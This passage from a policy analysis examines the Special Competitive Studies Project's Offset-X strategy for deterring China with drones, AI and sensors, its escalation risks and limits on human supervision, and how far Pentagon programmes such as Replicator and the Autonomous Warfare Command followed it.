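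Lyons and colleagues propose "dynamic deterrence", in which large numbers of cheap autonomous vehicles would constantly stay near Chinese forces in the air, on land, and on and under the sea. They concede that this makes accidents and miscalculation more likely, but they think that what US forces would learn about Chinese tactics justifies the risk. They do not estimate that risk, so it is hard to judge whether they are right. A constant presence could make a crisis calmer, since the United States would have less need to rush forces in, and the loss of a drone kills nobody. But SCSP expected in 2022 that cheap machines would "embolden commanders", and bolder commanders on both sides would make accidents more likely.

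The operations against censorship and command systems look riskier. In 2022 SCSP proposed helping Chinese citizens get past the censors during a war, so that their leaders would have to worry about security at home. SCSP argued in the same report that China's system puts the regime's security above the nation's. If so, the operation would threaten what Chinese leaders value most, and they could mistake a distraction for an attempt to overthrow them. Lynch and colleagues also wanted to create distrust between the PLA and its political leaders. A government that fears for its survival has less reason to limit a war, and SCSP warned that mounting losses might tempt nuclear powers to use nuclear weapons. Attacks on command links are also risky because Chinese leaders would need those links to order a ceasefire.

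SCSP's replies are partial. It placed the censorship operations in the context of war, and Lyons and colleagues want offensive cyber operations to be deliberate and proportionate. But the United States would have to break into Chinese networks in peacetime to use them in wartime, and Lynch and colleagues recommended seeking access to the PLA's AI systems in the near term. If China found the intruders, it could not tell whether they were there to spy or to attack. The United States has the same problem with Chinese malware in its own infrastructure. Secret access is also a poor deterrent, because the United States would lose it by revealing it. The benefits are uncertain too. SCSP called authoritarian regimes "brittle" in 2022, but Lynch and colleagues described Chinese censorship in 2023 as robust and generally effective.

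SCSP has acknowledged that a transparent battlefield can reward the side that strikes first. In its 2022 report, it predicted that sensors would reveal preparations for war earlier, giving diplomats and commanders more time to deter it, but would also create "a temptation for preemption". When a visible force can be hit within minutes, the side that blinds the other first gains a large advantage. Schmidt and Bajraktari repeated the warning in their 2025 letter, but they also praised AI for providing the early warnings "we need to act first", which Chinese planners could reasonably find alarming.

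The best answer to this in SCSP's plan is dispersal and resilience. Spreading forces across a hundred small units with backup communications links denies an attacker the few targets that might decide the war, such as large bases and aircraft carriers. The advantage disappears if all those units rely on a handful of satellites or data centres, which would become the obvious first targets.

It is also unclear how well people could supervise machines at this speed. In 2022 SCSP made no recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons. It said that any military use of new technology should comply with the laws of armed conflict, and it expected autonomous systems to work under human supervision. By 2025 Lyons and colleagues described swarms that cooperate with "minimal, direct human control". People would set the strategy and intent, while machines would make some tactical decisions. In one of their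 scenarios, an AI system plans the response to a missile attack and commanders approve it before the missiles land.

Autonomous attack is harder for the island unit than for missile defence, because ships carry people and incoming missiles don't. With modified civilian ferries in the invasion fleet, a drone that has lost its link might have to tell a ferry full of soldiers from one full of civilians. The PLA can stop the drone by jamming if it has to wait for a person's approval, but letting it attack without approval leaves the most important decision unsupervised. Commanders could limit the danger by restricting such drones to certain areas and types of ship, but modified ferries are hard to classify by type.

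Lyons and colleagues say commanders should train with AI systems until they understand how to supervise them. Training would help, but Schmidt and Bajraktari write that no person or group can absorb all the analysis now available. A commander who cannot follow the analysis can do little more than accept or reject the system's recommendations. SCSP wants to corrupt the data that Chinese AI relies on and expects China to try the same, so accepting those recommendations on trust would be dangerous.

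### Sensing, AI and autonomy

In 2025 Lyons and colleagues rebuilt the strategy around three technologies: sensors, AI and autonomous machines. Large numbers of sensors, from satellites to underwater microphones, would give US forces better information. AI would use that information to speed up decisions, and autonomous machines built in huge quantities would carry them out. The sensors would also send data to laboratories and factories so that engineers could improve the next batch of machines. Lyons and colleagues moved distributed operations, human-machine teaming and software to an annex but still treated them as essential.

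In the 2023 version, an island unit's main strength was that it could fight after the network had failed. Schmidt and Bajraktari now compare the whole force to a living organism with AI as its brain, and Lyons and colleagues want data from any sensor to reach any weapon that needs it. This is closer to the network-centric idea that Lynch and colleagues had distanced themselves from. To cope with broken links, Lyons and colleagues want networks that reroute data and fail gradually, and front-line machines that can continue without headquarters. But a unit that lost contact would still lose the shared picture that gives the triad its speed, and would have to rely on its own drones and judgement.

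The triad is also hard to reconcile with the retreat from supremacy, a goal that Lyons and colleagues now call "presently unrealistic". To stop a landing on Taiwan, the United States has to sink enough ships, and dispersed units might do that without being superior everywhere. But a force designed to see, decide and strike before China can respond needs a lasting lead in speed. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain that lead, they might see a reason to attack sooner.

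## How it was received and what the Pentagon adopted

Several of the articles that introduced Offset-X to defence readers came from people who had worked on it. Work and Schmidt wrote one for The Atlantic. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, and Luke Vannurden wrote another, *Emerging 'Offset-X' Strategy Addresses Chinese Threat* (2023), for National Defense Magazine. Vannurden was on SCSP's staff and co-wrote both the 2023 and 2025 reports. Both reports list Montgomery as a senior adviser, but the note under the article mentioned only his post at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Justin Lynch and Jung-Ju Lee, SCSP's two defence directors, argued for Offset-X in Breaking Defense, whose editors told readers that the pair were presenting their own group's findings.

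All of this is advocacy, but it does not oversell the plan. Montgomery and Vannurden wrote that it would take "significant prototyping, experimenting and wargaming" to find out which technologies suited which military problems. Lynch and Lee called Offset-X a starting point and admitted that the Third Offset had not yet matched the impact of the first two.

James Holmes, a Naval War College professor outside SCSP, reviewed the 2022 version in 19FortyFive. He praised its account of how war was changing and agreed that a military that lets junior people use their judgement will out-innovate one that stifles them. But he objected that Offset-X relies on the advantages of a free society with free allies, which he found "vaguer and harder to harness". Earlier offsets set one technology against another, he argued, so planners could roughly forecast how a nuclear weapon or guided missile would change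 the military balance. He wanted to know what military benefits openness would bring.

The May 2023 report offers a partial answer. Lynch and colleagues turn "initiative" into things a commander could order, such as exercises that reward local decisions and permission for front-line units to write some of their own software. They also propose a scorecard to track how far each service has adopted human-machine teaming, but it wouldn't measure the results Holmes was asking about. Nobody has yet shown how much combat power the United States gets from being an open society.

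Other doubts concern how much technology can achieve. CSIS thinks the Third Offset failed to offset anything. Lynch and colleagues concede in a footnote that the United States had an unusually large technological lead in Afghanistan and Iraq and still struggled to achieve its aims. Those were counter-insurgency wars, and sinking an invasion fleet is a more technical problem, but the admission still raises doubts about a strategy that describes itself as "technology-centered".

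Schmidt's business interests have also drawn criticism. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and firms connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. His spokesperson told CNBC that he had followed all the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon that December about possible conflicts of interest. Schmidt later went into the drone business, and in July 2025 his company Swift Beat agreed to make drones for Ukraine. Two months later, he and Bajraktari signed the letter that opens *Offset-X Evolved*. They write that drones, and the industry that produces them, are becoming the most important weapon on the battlefield, without mentioning Swift Beat. The claim may well be right, and plenty of evidence from Ukraine supports it, but Schmidt stands to gain if the Pentagon acts on it.

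The 2025 revision got news coverage, including *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command* (Waterman, 2025), a report on the launch that quotes only SCSP staff.

### Influence or agreement?

Pentagon policy has moved towards Offset-X since 2022, but that does not show that Offset-X moved it. Four kinds of evidence could help to show influence:

- **Explicit citation.** An official or a Pentagon document credits Offset-X. This would be the strongest evidence.
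- **Adopted recommendations.** The Pentagon does what SCSP asked. This counts for more when the request was specific and few others were making it.
- **Timing.** A policy that came first cannot be a result of Offset-X. A policy that came afterwards might be.
- **Shared personnel.** People who move between SCSP and the government can carry ideas with them, in either direction.

Offset-X cannot have prompted many of the Pentagon efforts that resemble it, because they began earlier. The Pentagon started joint all-domain command and control, its effort to connect the sensors and weapons of every service, in 2019. The army published its concept for fighting across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace in 2018. In 2020 the Marine Corps launched Force Design 2030, which gave up tanks for missiles and small dispersed units, and Lynch and colleagues held it up as a model for the other services. The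 air force was already planning to scatter its aircraft among many small airfields, a practice it calls Agile Combat Employment. Dispersed operations, the first of SCSP's ten lines of work, were therefore service policy before Offset-X. SCSP added the argument that the services should go further and do it together.

SCSP and the Pentagon have many people in common, which makes it hard to tell how much Offset-X influenced the Pentagon. Bajraktari served under Work at the Pentagon and was later chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser. By 2025 SCSP's senior advisers included Ely Ratner, who had run Indo-Pacific policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Michael Brown, a former head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. An air force fellow helped write the 2025 report. Given these ties, SCSP and the Pentagon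 would probably have reached similar conclusions even if nobody in government had read Offset-X.

The case that Offset-X influenced the Pentagon is weakest on citation. Lyons and colleagues had good reason in 2025 to list the policies their earlier work had inspired, but they claim none. Schmidt and Bajraktari say in their letter that events have "validated" the strategy's main ideas, which does not amount to claiming that the Pentagon followed them. When Bajraktari spoke to Manea that October, he credited the Third Offset, rather than Offset-X, with providing the intellectual foundation for the way US forces now plan to fight. Asked about a network to link the services' weapons in the Pacific, he said only that he hoped the Third Offset had inspired it.

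### Five requests and what became of them

Some of SCSP's requests were specific enough to check. The table compares five of them with the situation in September 2025, when Lyons and colleagues reviewed progress.

| What SCSP asked for | Position in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI decision aids, with a first working version by 2025 | In use, but advanced uses largely confined to isolated units |
| The Pentagon's 2020 spectrum strategy carried out by 2025 | Not assessed by Lyons and colleagues |
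| Cheap drone wingmen for fighter aircraft, in large numbers | An air force plan, with no large fleet yet |
| Faster security approval for new software | Still "lethargic", according to Lyons and colleagues |
| Offset-X as the framework for the annual defence bill | Lyons and colleagues name no bill that used it |

The decision aids came closest to being adopted. The best example is the XVIII Airborne Corps's use of AI in targeting. But the corps had developed those methods with Project Maven, which predates SCSP, and Lyons and colleagues found that the vast majority of US forces had yet to adopt anything similar.

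The spectrum strategy explains how US forces should keep using radio and radar while an enemy jams them. Lynch and colleagues complained in 2023 that the Pentagon had been slow to carry it out and was still working on a roadmap. The strategy's omission from the 2025 review is surprising because so much of Offset-X depends on surviving Chinese jamming.

The drone wingmen, or Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were an air force project before SCSP wrote about them. SCSP added a proposal to start with a cheap version, buy it in large numbers and improve it through software updates. All the services plan to field units that mix people and autonomous machines, but Lyons and colleagues give a ten-year horizon for these units, while the deterrence gap was expected to open in 2025.

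Before a program can run on a military network, an official has to certify that it is secure. Lynch and colleagues wanted one agency to issue certificates that the rest of the Pentagon could accept without repeating the work. They also wanted lighter checks where the risk was low. Two years later, Lyons and colleagues still called the approval process lethargic.

The Pentagon has made more progress on buying software. In 2020 it introduced the Software Acquisition Pathway, which lets a programme release software in frequent small updates instead of one large delivery after years of work. Only 82 programmes had adopted it by March 2025, when Hegseth formally endorsed it. Lyons and colleagues do not say how many could have done so, so it is hard to judge how poor a result that is. They worry that programmes will now adopt the pathway's paperwork but carry on as before.

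On dispersal, they credit the air force with requesting more than $500 million in 2025 to spread out its aircraft, but note that many of the army's new systems will not be fully in service until the 2030s. Joint command and control has lacked a common framework for measuring what each service contributes. They approve of the Pentagon's decision in August 2025 to scrap its old system for approving joint weapons requirements, but say nobody yet has the authority to replace it with something better.

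Lyons and colleagues have an interest in reporting slow progress, because it strengthens the case for the reforms they propose. Still, an organisation trying to exaggerate its influence would be unlikely to write this review.

### Replicator and what followed it

Replicator looks like the policy that Offset-X is most likely to have inspired. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it on 28 August 2023, three months after the May report. She promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in numbers. Her plan was close to what SCSP meant by attritable mass.

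Replicator was ambitious for its size. A few months after the launch, the Associated Press warned of immense technological and personnel challenges (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). The Pentagon planned to spend $1 billion over the first two years (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). A second phase, to defend against small drones, was to be funded from the 2026 budget (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push*). By January 2025, days before the change of administration, the whole effort faced an "uncertain future" (Robertson, 2025).

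Replicator missed its target. Press reports after the August 2025 deadline put the number of machines delivered in the hundreds. The Pentagon handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Lyons and colleagues also complained that about a fifth of the budget for the first batch went on a fifteen-year-old type of loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it).

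Bajraktari, SCSP's president, told Manea that Replicator realised the vision of the Third Offset, and he wanted the Pentagon to speed it up. Because he traces the programme to Work's ideas of 2014, Hicks's announcement of it three months after the May report is weak evidence that the report influenced it.

The next administration kept the aim but changed the method. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones more like ammunition than like aircraft, and let lower-level commanders buy them. In December the army announced it would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The army expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027.

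That works out at roughly $2,900 a drone. Replicator had the same budget over the same period but aimed for thousands of machines, mostly because it was buying different kinds. The army's order is a real move towards mass, but most small drones lack the range for a war around Taiwan, so it adds less to the island's defence than you would expect from its size.

Hegseth then began to consolidate the scattered drone programmes. In the summer of 2026 he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned "offensive and defensive systems" who would report directly to the top of the Pentagon, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. The new post partly matches the central office on counter-autonomy that Lynch and colleagues had asked for in 2023, but they wanted counter-autonomy to cover more than shooting down drones, including attacks on Chinese AI.

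Two strategy documents from January 2026 overlap with Offset-X. The National Defense Strategy puts the US homeland first and promises to deter China by denial along the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. The Pentagon's AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and sets up projects on swarms and on AI agents that help manage battles. SCSP would welcome most of this. But the overlap is weak evidence of Offset-X's influence, because denial was also the Third Offset's theory of victory, as Bajraktari told Manea, and many people in Washington were recommending swarms by 2026.

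### What SCSP asked for next

Lyons and colleagues concluded from their review that the Pentagon's institutions were a bigger obstacle than its technology, and they proposed four changes:

- Each service would spend at least 20% of its procurement budget on "evolving" technologies, the kind that improve within months.
- At least 1% of the defence budget would go into an innovation fund that the defence secretary could spend quickly, in consultation with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
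- A Joint Warfare and Innovation Command would work out how the services should fight together and buy the equipment to do it.
- A Digital Command, staffed by a new Digital Warfare Corps, would take over from Cyber Command and, according to Waterman, add electronic warfare and influence operations.

The 20% rule is a response to their finding that over 80% of drone money stayed in research. The figure appears in the history of their fictional war but comes from an analysis of real budgets. Companies often win a research contract, build something that works and then find nobody has money to buy it. A guaranteed share of procurement would give them a customer, but it would also give every service a reason to call its existing purchases "evolving", much as Lyons and colleagues fear that old programmes will be passed off as modern software projects.

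US defence spending is close to $1 trillion a year, so a 1% innovation fund would be nearly $10 billion, about twenty times what Replicator had planned to spend annually. The secretary could move this money without waiting for the annual budget, which is useful when drones change every few weeks. That flexibility would also weaken Congress's control over what the Pentagon buys, and Lyons and colleagues say little about how Congress would supervise the fund.

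Lyons and colleagues also have to explain why a new joint command would do better than the last one, Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon closed in 2011. They say themselves that its mission is unclear even in hindsight. They answer that the new command would have the authority to develop and acquire equipment. Waterman reports that the innovation fund would eventually become the new command's budget.

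A year later the Pentagon announced something similar. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants it to "fuse procurement with operations", so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can keep changing their machines as they learn. Each military department will also create career paths for specialists in autonomy. Lynch and colleagues had made a related proposal for permanent careers for software developers, data scientists and AI engineers. The command does not exist yet. It needs legislation, and a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for its planned start on 1 October 2027.

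This is the closest match so far between an SCSP proposal and a Pentagon decision, and the timing fits. The other evidence suggests that SCSP was not the source. Hegseth presented the command as a lesson from Ukraine, and Vincent's report does not mention Offset-X. Owen West, who runs the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt. For a separate study of future warfare, the Pentagon chose Elon Musk, the drone manufacturer Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. None of them is among the leaders, authors or advisers that SCSP listed in 2025.

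The new command is also narrower than the one SCSP wanted. At the launch of the 2025 report, according to Waterman, its co-author James Ryseff complained that people talk about sensors, AI and autonomy in silos, when they should think of them as "interconnected gears". A command for autonomous machines would bring the services' robots together, but it could leave them separate from the satellites, ships and crewed aircraft they would have to fight alongside.

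The money has grown faster than the institutions. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for what it calls Drone Dominance, according to Oliverio:

| Part of the request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Getting autonomous machines to work together | 4.5 |
| Institutions and staff | 4.3 |

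In October 2026 Hegseth also sought about $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Oliverio describes this as separate from the 2027 request but says the budget documents don't make clear whether it is the same money, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

If Congress approves, $16.9 billion for purchases would largely address SCSP's complaint that drones never leave the laboratory. But Hegseth calls the $50 billion a one-time investment. Lyons and colleagues argued that private companies will build factories only if they can count on sustained orders, which a single payment does not provide.
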